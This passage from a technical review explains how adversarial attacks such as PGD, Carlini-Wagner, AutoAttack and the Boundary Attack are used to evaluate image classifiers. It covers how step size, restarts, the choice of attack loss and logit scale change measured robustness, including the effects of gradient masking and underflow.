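| PGD, third step, after projection | (0.43, 0.25) | −0.07 |

The single step uses the whole budget on a and leaves the prediction unchanged. PGD also begins with a, but once a has grown, b affects the score, so the new gradient includes b. The third step reaches (0.60, 0.35), about 0.7 from the start, and the projection reduces that distance to 0.5. PGD therefore finds an error that the single step missed, within the same budget.

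### Step size, number of steps and restarts

PGD can still miss an error if its settings are poor. Suppose the score depends on one input as |a − 0.5| − 0.1, with a budget of ε = 1 and a start at a = 0. This function is 1-Lipschitz and negative only when a is between 0.4 and 0.6. With a step size of 0.7, the attack jumps to 0.7, where the slope is reversed, so it jumps back to 0 and repeats the cycle indefinitely. With a step size of 0.25, it reaches 0.5 on the second step. Steps can also be too short, since ten steps of ε/100 cover at most a tenth of the budget.

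*MemLoss* (2025) uses typical settings, with 40 steps of 0.01, five restarts and ε = 8/255. Each step is about a third of ε, so seven steps are enough to move a pixel across its whole allowed range, from −ε to +ε.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, remove the need to choose a step size. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress periodically, at steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on in a run of 100. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far. It also carries over part of each move into the next one. Without this carry-over, halving is still enough to escape the loop in the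 example, because steps of 0.35 lead to a = 0.35 and a step of 0.175 from there lands at 0.525.

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models. It reduced average accuracy to 54.00%, slightly lower than the 54.84% left by the most successful fixed-step version.

The number of steps PGD needs depends on the network. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levelled off after a small number of steps on their MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. Lee and Chandrakasan reported on a network trained with an excessive penalty on large weights. It appeared more robust against five steps of PGD, keeping 7.11% accuracy compared with 0.12% for a network without the penalty, but its accuracy was below 0.1% after 100 steps. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines, recommends doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack finds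 no more errors, and mentions cases that needed a million steps.

A restart repeats the whole search from another random point, and the evaluator counts an image as broken if any run succeeds. If each run has a 10% chance of breaking a certain image, twenty runs will all miss the error only 12% of the time. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), increasing the attack to 100 steps without restarts lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator who used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts measured 52.9%. That evaluation covered 1,000 images, so sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points could explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

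Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points for each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Later attacks have lowered the measured accuracy of many models, partly by changing the loss. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that random starting points are a poor choice and that most attacks overestimate robustness even with many steps.

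### The smallest perturbation: Carlini and Wagner's attack

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and maximise the loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead search for the shortest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where f is the amount by which the target class's logit trails the highest of the other logits, and is zero once the target leads. The constant c sets the price of failing to reach the target class. If c is too small, the attack prefers to stay near the image and never crosses the boundary. If it is too large, the attack rushes across without regard to distance. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations grew longer.

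Carlini and Wagner therefore find c by binary search. In their comparison of loss functions, they used 20 rounds, each with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser. To keep pixel values within their limits without clipping, they write each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for every w, and optimise w. They also start from several random points near the image. An evaluator who will accept any wrong class can run the attack once for each wrong class and keep the shortest perturbation.

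One search per image gives the distance to the error it found, and comparing these distances with ε gives the accuracy under attack at every budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each budget. The perturbations can be so small that rounding pixel values to 256 levels when the image is stored may undo the error. Carlini and Wagner therefore round the result and, if necessary, change one pixel at a time until the attack works again.

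### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune for each network. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images for which the previous ones found no error, and an image counts towards attacked accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

| Component | Method | Standard settings |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Raises the usual loss within the budget | One run of 100 steps |
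| Auto-PGD with a targeted logit-ratio loss | Aims at one wrong class at a time, with a loss unaffected by the logit scale | Nine target classes, 100 steps each |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary | Nine target classes, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | Tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, repeatedly applies the distance rule from the linear example and needs no step size. At each step, it replaces the network with its linear approximation and finds the points on the approximate boundary, within the pixel limits, that are nearest to the current point and to the original image. It then moves to a weighted average of the two, which keeps the search near the original. When it finds an error, it shrinks the perturbation by a tenth and keeps looking for a smaller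 one.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, the accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

### Do small gradients hinder an attack?

A Lipschitz constraint limits the gradient of every logit to a length of at most L, and gradient attenuation can shorten it further. Short gradients alone don't protect a network from FGSM and PGD, because both attacks discard the gradient's length. If we divide all the weights in the linear example by 1,000, each entry of the score's gradient shrinks from 1/28 to 1/28,000 but keeps its sign, so FGSM still lowers every pixel by 0.025. The normalised ℓ2 step doesn't change either. The score falls to 0.0007, and the boundary stays where it was. An attack that moved by α · g, without taking the sign or dividing by the gradient's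 length, would take steps a thousand times smaller.

Gradient shrinkage alone stops a sign or normalised step only if the numbers become too small for the computer to represent and turn into zeros (underflow). Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps full precision down to about 10⁻³⁸. If every layer kept 90% of the gradient's length, a network would need more than 800 layers to reach that limit.

Underflow is much more likely to come from the loss. When the true class leads by a wide margin, cross-entropy is almost flat, and a margin of 100 multiplies the gradient by about 10⁻⁴³. Yu, Xu and Su (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identify underflow and rounding as key causes of the errors that make cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness. A 1-Lipschitz network has small margins, which makes this failure less likely unless the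 logits are later multiplied by a large number.

Carlini and Wagner's attack does depend on the gradient's size, because it minimises the squared distance plus a constant c times the loss. In the linear example, this sum is t² + c · (0.7 − t), where t is the distance moved towards the boundary. The minimum is at t = c/2, so the attack reaches the boundary only if c is at least 1.4. Dividing the weights by 1,000 raises this threshold to 1,400.

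The same calculation gives a rough comparison of the two networks that Brau and colleagues plotted. If each is linear between the image and the boundary, the attack needs a c of about 0.001 for the unconstrained ResNet-56 and at least 0.34 for the 1-Lipschitz network. A wide binary search covers both, but one whose upper limit suits ordinary networks could stop too early on a constrained network and make it appear robust. FAB avoids this problem because multiplying the logits by a positive constant does not change its result, as Croce and Hein prove.

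A gradient that points the wrong way hinders an attack more than a small gradient does, and a Lipschitz constraint doesn't prevent it. For example, the score |a − 0.5| − 0.1 has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at its kink, as the score of a gradient-preserving network might, but steps of 0.7 still miss the error.

Lee and Chandrakasan tested a network with spectral normalisation and residual connections. Because of the residual connections, the normalisation encouraged a small Lipschitz constant L but did not guarantee that L was at most 1. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the network's accuracy was 31.50% against FGSM and 7.50% against PGD. These accuracies fell to 9.86% and 2.25% when they aimed the loss at the second most likely class, smoothed the kinks in the network when computing gradients, and chose better starting points. An ordinary network's accuracy against FGSM also fell, from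 21.90% to 5.94%, so the original FGSM attack overstated robustness even without spectral normalisation.

### An attack without gradients

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted class. It starts from an image that the network misclassifies, usually random noise, and moves towards the original image while keeping the prediction wrong.

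1. Take a random step sideways, at the same distance from the original image.
2. If the prediction is still wrong, take a small step towards the original. Otherwise, discard the sideways step.
3. Keep the new point if the network still misclassifies it.
4. Adjust both step sizes and repeat.

Near a smooth boundary, about half of the short sideways steps should stay misclassified. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to look flat, and the attack shortens them. It stops when no useful step towards the original input remains.

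The size and direction of the gradient don't affect this search, and neither does the logit scale. On CIFAR-10, the median squared length of the attack's perturbations was less than a quarter of FGSM's and about three quarters of Carlini and Wagner's. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were shorter. The attack needs more computation because each run of the network gives it only one class label.

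### Checking for gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference whose robustness to white-box attacks was claimed but not certified. Seven relied on gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial perturbations. New attacks broke six of these defences completely and the seventh partially.

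A gradient-free attack can expose this. A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has, plus the gradients, so a well-run PGD attack should find at least as many errors. If the Boundary Attack or Square Attack breaks images that survived PGD at the same budget, then PGD missed harmful perturbations, either because the gradients were unhelpful or because its settings were poor. Poor settings are the cause in the |a − 0.5| example, where PGD with steps of 0.7 from a = 0 never finds the error, while a random guess within the budget finds it one time in ten. In both cases, the accuracy measured under PGD is too high.

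Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues found such a case while building *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models. The paper that introduced the model reported 52.4% accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and more than 10 percentage points of the drop came from Square Attack, which ran after the gradient-based attacks. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts reduced accuracy to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

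Athalye and colleagues list four other warning signs:

- FGSM finds more errors than PGD.
- Random sampling within the budget finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not produce more errors.
- An unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified, although the attacker could replace each one with a picture of something else.

The absence of these signs is weaker evidence than their presence. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. An attack that averaged the gradient over many draws of the noise still broke it. Gradient-free attacks are also much less efficient on images with thousands of pixel values, so one that finds nothing new may have run out of queries. *MemLoss* adds steps and restarts to PGD to rule out masking. This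 test is not enough by itself, because more steps along a misleading gradient may also find nothing, but *MemLoss* also uses AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack.

Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, provide some evidence about networks whose training encourages a Lipschitz bound but doesn't prove one. During training they penalised the largest gradient of the loss in each batch of images. They then ran seven attacks, including FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and the Boundary Attack. PGD in the matching norm was the strongest on every network, with or without the penalty. If the penalty had protected the networks mainly by making their gradients less useful to an attacker, the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, should have done better than PGD. But they ran it for only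 5,000 steps on 1,000 images, and a longer run might have found more errors.

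## How the attack loss and the scale of the logits change the result

PGD follows the gradient of whatever loss the attacker chooses. Two evaluators who attack the same network with the same budget and number of steps, but different losses, can measure accuracies almost 40 percentage points apart. With cross-entropy, the result also depends on the overall size of the logits, even though rescaling them changes neither the predictions nor the certified radius. This scale needs particular care in Lipschitz-constrained networks because it varies so widely. A 1-Lipschitz network has small logits, but some researchers multiply them by as much as 1,000.

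### Three losses and their gradients

Let z_i be the logit of class i, y the true class, and p_i the probability that softmax gives to class i, which is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j. Cross-entropy is

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ e^(z_j).

For each wrong class i, let d_i = ∇z_i − ∇z_y, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input. This is the direction in which class i catches up with the true class fastest. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient that Croce and Hein give for cross-entropy simplifies to

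∇CE = Σ p_i · d_i, summed over the wrong classes.

Cross-entropy therefore pulls the image towards every wrong class at once, and towards the more probable ones harder.

The margin loss comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack, but it also works with PGD. It is the highest wrong logit minus the true one, or −M for a correctly classified image:

CW = z_r − z_y, with gradient d_r,

where r is the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest logit. The loss is positive exactly when the network makes an error, so an error exists within the budget exactly when the highest value of the loss there is positive. Cross-entropy has no such property.

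Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit. For a correctly classified image, let D be the true class's lead over the class in third place, s. Then

DLR = −M / D, with gradient (1/D) · (d_r − (M/D) · d_s).

The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the input correctly and is positive when it doesn't. Its gradient points towards the runner-up class and partly away from the third-ranked class. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which replaces the runner-up with a chosen class t and divides by z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2, where z_(i) is the i-th largest logit.

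In the earlier example of a cat picture with logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for ship, dog trails cat by 2 and ship trails cat by 5. Cross-entropy gives the dog direction 95% of the weight and the ship direction 5%. The margin loss uses only the dog direction, and DLR subtracts 0.4 times the ship direction from the dog direction.

### What rescaling changes

Multiplying all the logits by a positive number c changes no prediction. As the cat example showed, it also leaves the certified radius unchanged if the evaluator multiplies L by c as well. The gradient of the margin loss becomes c times longer but keeps its direction, and PGD discards the length. The DLR gradient does not change, because d_r, d_s and D all grow by the same factor. The cross-entropy gradient can change direction, because its weights depend exponentially on the gaps. Dividing the cat picture's logits by ten reduces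 the gaps to 0.2 and 0.5, and dog's share of the weight falls from 95% to 57%. Multiplying them by ten leaves ship with almost no weight.

An image that fools the network with rescaled logits also fools the original, so an attacker can compute gradients at any convenient scale and test the resulting image on the original network.

### Large logits: the gradient vanishes

Computers usually run networks in 32-bit arithmetic, which stores numbers to 24 significant binary digits. If the true class's logit exceeds that of its only serious rival by g, then p_y = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and three thresholds for g matter.

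- At a gap of about 17 (24 · ln 2, or 16.6), the computer rounds 1 + e^(−g) to 1. The computed probability of the true class is then exactly 1, and the loss is exactly 0.
- At about 87, the rival's probability falls below the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic can store at full precision. Some hardware settings replace it with zero from here on.
- At about 103, it falls below the smallest positive number of any kind and becomes zero on all hardware.

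When the logit gap is between 17 and 87, PGD can move in a poor direction. One part of the gradient, p_r · ∇z_r, raises the rival's logit, and the other, −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y, lowers the true class's logit. The second part disappears when the computed p_y is 1. If the gradients of the two logits are perpendicular and equally long, the remaining part points 45 degrees away from the best direction. Auto-PGD also can't adjust its step size properly, because it relies on checking whether the loss has risen, and the computed loss is zero until the gap drops below 17.

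When the gap exceeds 103, the entire gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point, and the attacked accuracy is close to the ordinary accuracy. In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu calculate this threshold as 103.28 for 32-bit arithmetic, 744.44 for 64-bit and 16.64 for 16-bit. The 16-bit figure happens to match the gap at which 32-bit arithmetic rounds p_y to 1, but in 16-bit arithmetic the whole gradient becomes zero there.

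Ordinary training can produce gaps this large, because nothing stops the weights from growing. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a small CIFAR-10 network without penalizing large weights, and many of the images that survived FGSM had a loss below 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a gap of more than 18. They tried dividing the logits by a constant and targeting the second most likely class, and found that targeting generally worked better. Targeting works because the cross-entropy of an improbable class is large, and so is its gradient. When the true class has nearly all the probability, following that gradient moves the image in the direction d_r, just as the margin loss does.

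On another ordinary network, which used batch normalisation, changing the target lowered accuracy under FGSM from 28.66% to 9.93% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%. For a fair comparison, Lee and Chandrakasan gave the original PGD attack as many runs as the modified attack used in total. Penalising large weights reduced the problem, as expected from the explanation. On the first network, the remedy lowered accuracy under FGSM by 8.71 percentage points without the penalty and by 4.48 points with it.

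Some published defences had far larger logits. Yu and Xu found gaps of about 5,000 to 25,000 between the top two logits of a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was 81.30%. Croce and Hein measured an accuracy of 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, but 41.16% with the targeted DLR loss. To test the effect of scale alone, they ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 images, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. At the original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Rescaling restored the gradient and greatly reduced the measured accuracy.

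In their FAB paper, Croce and Hein report an even clearer case, a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues attacked at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Step size | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | ε/10 | 90.2% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | ε/2 | 90.2% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, logits divided by 10⁶ | ε/10 | 12.9% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, logits divided by 10⁶ | ε/2 | 2.5% |
| FAB | none needed | 0.3% |

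A larger step made no difference at the original scale because PGD had no gradient to follow. After rescaling restored the gradient, PGD with the larger step found most of the remaining errors.

The results of Anil and colleagues fit the same pattern, and their networks, unlike those above, have a proven Lipschitz constant. They trained fully connected MNIST classifiers with an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 1,000, which amounts to multiplying the output of a 1-Lipschitz network by 1,000. The target margin in the training loss was 100 for some networks and 300 for others. They attacked with the margin loss, which they say was "necessary" to generate attacks on the MaxMin network with the target of 300. It also produced stronger attacks on the other networks.

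Anil and colleagues do not say why, but their settings suggest a reason. A gap of 100 is between the second and third thresholds above, and a gap of 300 is far beyond the third. Cross-entropy would therefore have had no gradient on any image that met the target of 300. With L = 1 and a target of 0.3, the certified radii would have been the same, but the gradient would not have vanished.

Underflow was probably not the only obstacle. PGD also worked poorly on this network, and Anil and colleagues had to run it for 200 steps and start it much closer to the original image than usual. With these settings, PGD produced an error rate of 77.7% at ε = 0.3, compared with 62.2% for FGSM. They do not report error rates for cross-entropy, so it is unknown how much the choice of loss changed the result.

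### Small logits: the gradient points towards too many classes

As the logits shrink, the softmax probabilities approach equality, and the cross-entropy gradient gives almost equal weight to every wrong class. Some of those classes are too far to reach within the perturbation budget, and moving towards them can take the attack away from the nearest error.

Suppose two rivals trail the true class by 0.1 and 1.0. The nearer one catches up fastest in the direction (1, 0) and the other in the direction (−0.9, 0.44), which is almost opposite. Both catch up by about 1 per unit of distance, so the nearest error is 0.1 away. At the original scale, the weights are proportional to e^(−0.1) = 0.905 and e^(−1) = 0.368, and the cross-entropy gradient points along

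0.905 · (1, 0) + 0.368 · (−0.9, 0.44) = (0.57, 0.16),

about 16 degrees from the direction of the nearer rival. Dividing the logits by ten changes the weights to 0.990 and 0.905. The gradient then points along (0.18, 0.40), about 66 degrees away. The table gives the angle for each loss at four scales.

| Logits | Gaps to the two rivals | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 2,000 | 200 and 2,000 | no gradient | 0° | 2° |
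| Multiplied by 10 | 1 and 10 | 0° | 0° | 2° |
| Unchanged | 0.1 and 1.0 | 16° | 0° | 2° |
| Divided by 10 | 0.01 and 0.1 | 66° | 0° | 2° |

With an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, taking more steps cannot make the attack on the divided logits succeed. The highest cross-entropy within the budget is at about (0.08, 0.18), where the true class still leads. Even an attack that maximises the loss perfectly therefore makes the image appear robust, although an error exists at half the distance. The attack would need a budget of about 0.24 to find an error, whereas at the original scale it succeeds with a budget of 0.2.

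Lipschitz-constrained networks are likely to have this problem. The 1-Lipschitz CIFAR-10 network that Brau and colleagues plotted had a margin of about 0.34 on their example image. If the other eight wrong classes each trailed the top class by 1.0, the runner-up would get only 19% of the cross-entropy weight on the wrong classes. Multiplying the logits by ten for the attack would raise that share to 99%, but multiplying them by 1,000 would make the gradient vanish. A temperature used in training helps the attack only if the attacker applies it too.

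*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) offers the most direct evidence of the effect. It examined 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. One, by Jin and Rinard, had logits close to zero and never gave any class a probability above 0.51. Its accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was 52.34%. Dividing each image's logits by the largest absolute value among them, and multiplying by a constant, reduced that accuracy to 18.29%.

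However, small logits do not fully explain that network's apparent robustness. The direction of the margin loss's gradient does not depend on the scale of the logits, yet Auto-PGD left the network with 47.78% accuracy when it used the margin loss, compared with 21.33% when it used the DLR loss.

In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and multiplied its logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. The network's accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy changed markedly with the factor. Their own attack replaces each logit with the cosine of the angle between the output of the last hidden layer and the weight vector of the class. Rescaling the logits does not change these angles, and the accuracy measured under this attack stayed stable.

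Yu and Xu controlled the scale more closely by rescaling the logits of a TRADES network at every step of PGD so that the gap between the top two was a fixed number T. The attack was strongest with T near 1. It grew weaker as T approached zero and failed completely once T passed the underflow threshold.

Their own results are evidence against their claim that rounding errors cause the weakness at small T. The pattern was similar in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic apart from the underflow threshold, even though rounding errors should be hundreds of millions of times smaller in 64-bit than in 32-bit. Their calculation showing that rounding errors grow at small T uses only two classes, so cross-entropy has only one direction to follow. With ten classes, the pull towards distant rival classes should cause the same weakness at any precision.

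Whatever the cause, their proposed loss, MIFPE, is a useful remedy. It is cross-entropy with the logits divided by the current gap between the top two, so that T stays near 1. The attack treats this gap as a constant when it computes the gradient. When the logits of several other classes are about equally far below that of the true class, all of those classes contribute to the loss. As one of their logits approaches that of the true class, the gap shrinks, the rescaling becomes stronger, and the loss concentrates on that class.

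### How much the choice of loss matters

Across 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, Croce and Hein measured average accuracies of 54.00% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual networks, the margin loss left up to 21 percentage points more accuracy than DLR, and never more than 5 points less. On one network, cross-entropy left 89 points more accuracy than the best attack, while the targeted DLR loss was within 12 points of the best attack on every network.

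Yu and Xu compared the losses under identical conditions, with 100 steps of PGD and the same step sizes. The table gives four of their CIFAR-10 results at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255.

| Network | Gap between top two logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | MIFPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding | below about 1 | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% |
| TRADES | below 10 | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% |
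| Atzmon and colleagues | about 5,000 to 25,000 | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% |
| Robustness library | not reported | 51.56% | 52.07% | 52.81% | 49.84% |

Cross-entropy did worst, relative to MIFPE, on the networks with very small and very large gaps, as expected from both scale effects. These networks also differ in architecture and training, so the table is not a controlled test of scale. On the last network, cross-entropy found more errors than either the margin loss or DLR, which the scale of the logits cannot explain.

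The choice of loss matters less for ℓ2 attacks, which most directly test an ℓ2 certificate. Croce and Hein call the differences between the three losses marginal on their ℓ2 networks. In Yu and Xu's seven ℓ2 comparisons, accuracy was at most 1.14 percentage points lower with MIFPE than with cross-entropy.

Almost all the networks in these comparisons relied on adversarial training or other defences without a proven Lipschitz constant. The exceptions are the networks of Anil and colleagues, who published no accuracies for cross-entropy in their comparison. Lee and Chandrakasan attacked a spectrally normalised network whose training encouraged a Lipschitz bound but did not guarantee it, and they changed the loss together with two other parts of the attack. The formulas predict how much the loss matters on a certified network, but these experiments did not measure it.

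### When the margin loss and DLR fail

The margin loss compares the true class only with the runner-up, which is not always the class with the nearest error. Suppose the ℓ2 budget is 0.5, and the runner-up trails the true class by 0.1 but gains only 0.1 per unit of distance, so it overtakes at a distance of 1. Another class trails by 0.3 but gains 1 per unit of distance in a perpendicular direction, so it overtakes at 0.3, which is within the budget.

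Starting from the original image, PGD with the margin loss uses the whole budget moving towards the runner-up, which still trails by 0.05 at the end. DLR does worse because its gradient points away from the third-place class, the only one the attack can reach within the budget. The loss rises from −0.33 to about −0.10, mostly because that class falls further behind and makes the denominator larger. Cross-entropy succeeds because its gradient depends on how fast each class gains as well as how far it trails. If the logits were 50 times larger, though, the cross-entropy gradient would point mainly towards the runner-up, and the attack would fail too.

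Random restarts help here because about a quarter of random starting points within the budget already have the faster-gaining class as the runner-up, and from those the margin loss finds the error. A targeted attack tries each class in turn, so it does not need a lucky starting point. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Croce and Hein found the targeted DLR attack stronger than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 cases, even though the untargeted attack had five restarts. For one network, switching to the targeted attack lowered accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

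DLR has its own weakness when two rivals are tied. The margin M then equals D, and the gradient becomes (∇z_r − ∇z_s)/D, which has no term for the gradient of the true class's logit. The attack's first step therefore separates the two rivals without necessarily bringing either closer to the true class. DLR also needs at least three classes, and its targeted version needs at least four, so neither can test a two-class network.

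Ignoring the other classes can measurably weaken an attack on real networks. In tests by Schwinn and colleagues, cross-entropy beat both the margin loss and DLR on 4 of 19 networks. Yu and Xu also used underflow to remove the lowest-scoring classes from the cross-entropy gradient, and found that the attack improved as more classes contributed to the gradient. They removed classes by enlarging the logits, so their test does not separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of scale.

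Cross-entropy also has an advantage on networks that add random noise. An image that is only just misclassified may be classified correctly on the next run, but an attack using cross-entropy keeps lowering the true class's probability after the first error. On one such network, Croce and Hein measured 11.69% accuracy under attack with cross-entropy and 15.88% with DLR.

No loss helps a gradient-based attack much if the classifier's function has jumps, because the gradient carries no information about what lies beyond a jump. The network described earlier, on which Square Attack exposed gradient masking, has such jumps. Its accuracy was 39.99% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 32.34% under Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, and 20.44% under Square Attack alone. A proven Lipschitz constant rules out jumps because a Lipschitz function is continuous.

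### Combining the losses

Since the losses fail on different images, an evaluator can run several in sequence, as AutoAttack does with cross-entropy and targeted DLR. For a Lipschitz-constrained network, it makes sense to also run cross-entropy at several logit scales, because the standard run uses only the network's original scale.

Schwinn and colleagues developed a loss called Jitter, which rescales the logits, measures the distance between the softmax output and the correct answer, and adds random noise to the output so that the attack tries more of the wrong classes. Attacks using Jitter found more errors than those using cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR on all 19 networks. On the Jin and Rinard network, adding the noise on top of rescaling reduced accuracy from 18.13% to 7.54%.

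The newest of these attacks, presented in April 2026 in Al-Najjar and Jelasity's *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, computes Auto-PGD's initial gradient with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR. A refined version first takes a few steps using a sign-reversed DLR loss aimed at the tenth-ranked class. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested both versions on adversarially trained networks, none of which were Lipschitz-constrained. The table gives results for one architecture, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 128/255.

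| Attack | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28% | 44.06% | 84.45% |
| DLR | 68.23% | 39.59% | 83.86% |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 43.01% | 84.06% |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 39.00% | 83.68% |
| Refined version | 67.44% | 38.94% | 83.65% |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 38.81% | 83.63% |

Starting with cross-entropy made the attack stronger than DLR alone in every column, while ending with cross-entropy made it weaker. This is consistent with the two-rival example above, in which cross-entropy first moves towards the class within reach and DLR first moves away from it. The refined version came within 0.15 percentage points of the targeted attack in all three columns. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, it took 275 seconds, compared with 1,938 for the targeted attack.

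## Attacks on a loss that does not match the classifier's decision

Cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR depend only on the class scores, so an attack that raises them at least targets the classifier's decision. Training code often adds other terms to the loss, and if the attack reuses this total loss, part of its gradient is unrelated to the predicted label.

### A training penalty inside the attacked loss

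Khan and colleagues disclose that they made this mistake. They train an embedding network φ, which turns an image into a short list of numbers, and a classification head then chooses the class from that list. Their noise-based penalty compares an image x with a noisy copy y:

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L² · ‖x − y‖²).

The training loss is the classification loss plus λ times this penalty. In preliminary experiments with L = 1, the attack maximised a loss that still included the penalty, which made the network appear much more robust than it was. The paper does not report by how much.

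Their explanation is that the penalty "directly works against adversarial attacks". They also give a more precise reason, which is that its gradient does not correspond to the model's predictions. Lowering the penalty during training does make attacks harder. But an attacker who maximises the total loss raises the penalty, which pulls the perturbation towards inputs around which the embedding stretches distances, whether or not the network misclassifies them.

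Suppose an image has two pixels, the true class loses its lead fastest in the direction (1, 1), the decision gradient, and the weighted penalty has the gradient (5, −5). The sum is (6, −4), so the sign step is (1, −1). Changing the first pixel lowers the lead by ε, and changing the second raises it by ε. The attack therefore gets no closer to the boundary at any budget, although the loss it maximises keeps rising. If the lead is 0.1, a sign step along the decision gradient alone reaches the boundary at ε = 0.05.

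More steps and restarts do not help if the gradients stay the same across the budget. The total loss is highest at (ε, −ε), where the lead is unchanged, so even a perfect search for the maximum ends at a correctly classified input. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call such a loss inconsistent. They broke thirteen published defences, almost all of which their designers had already tested with tailored attacks. They recommend leaving unnecessary terms out of the attack loss.

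The effect depends on the weight λ. With a weighted penalty gradient of (k, −k), the sign step is correct when k is below 1 and useless when k exceeds 1. Khan and colleagues chose λ = 10 for their main experiments, and at that weight an unweighted gradient of (0.5, −0.5) is enough to produce the (5, −5) above. An ℓ2 step degrades more gradually as k grows. Along (6, −4), the lead falls by 0.28 per unit of distance instead of 1.41, so the attack needs about five times the budget.

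In a real image, the penalty would set the direction of change for some pixels, and the classifier's decision would set it for the rest. Suppose every pixel matters equally to the decision and the penalty sets the signs of 80% of them, effectively at random. Half of those changes help the attack and half hurt it, so they cancel out. The attack then makes only 20% of the possible progress, and the boundary again appears five times as far away as it is.

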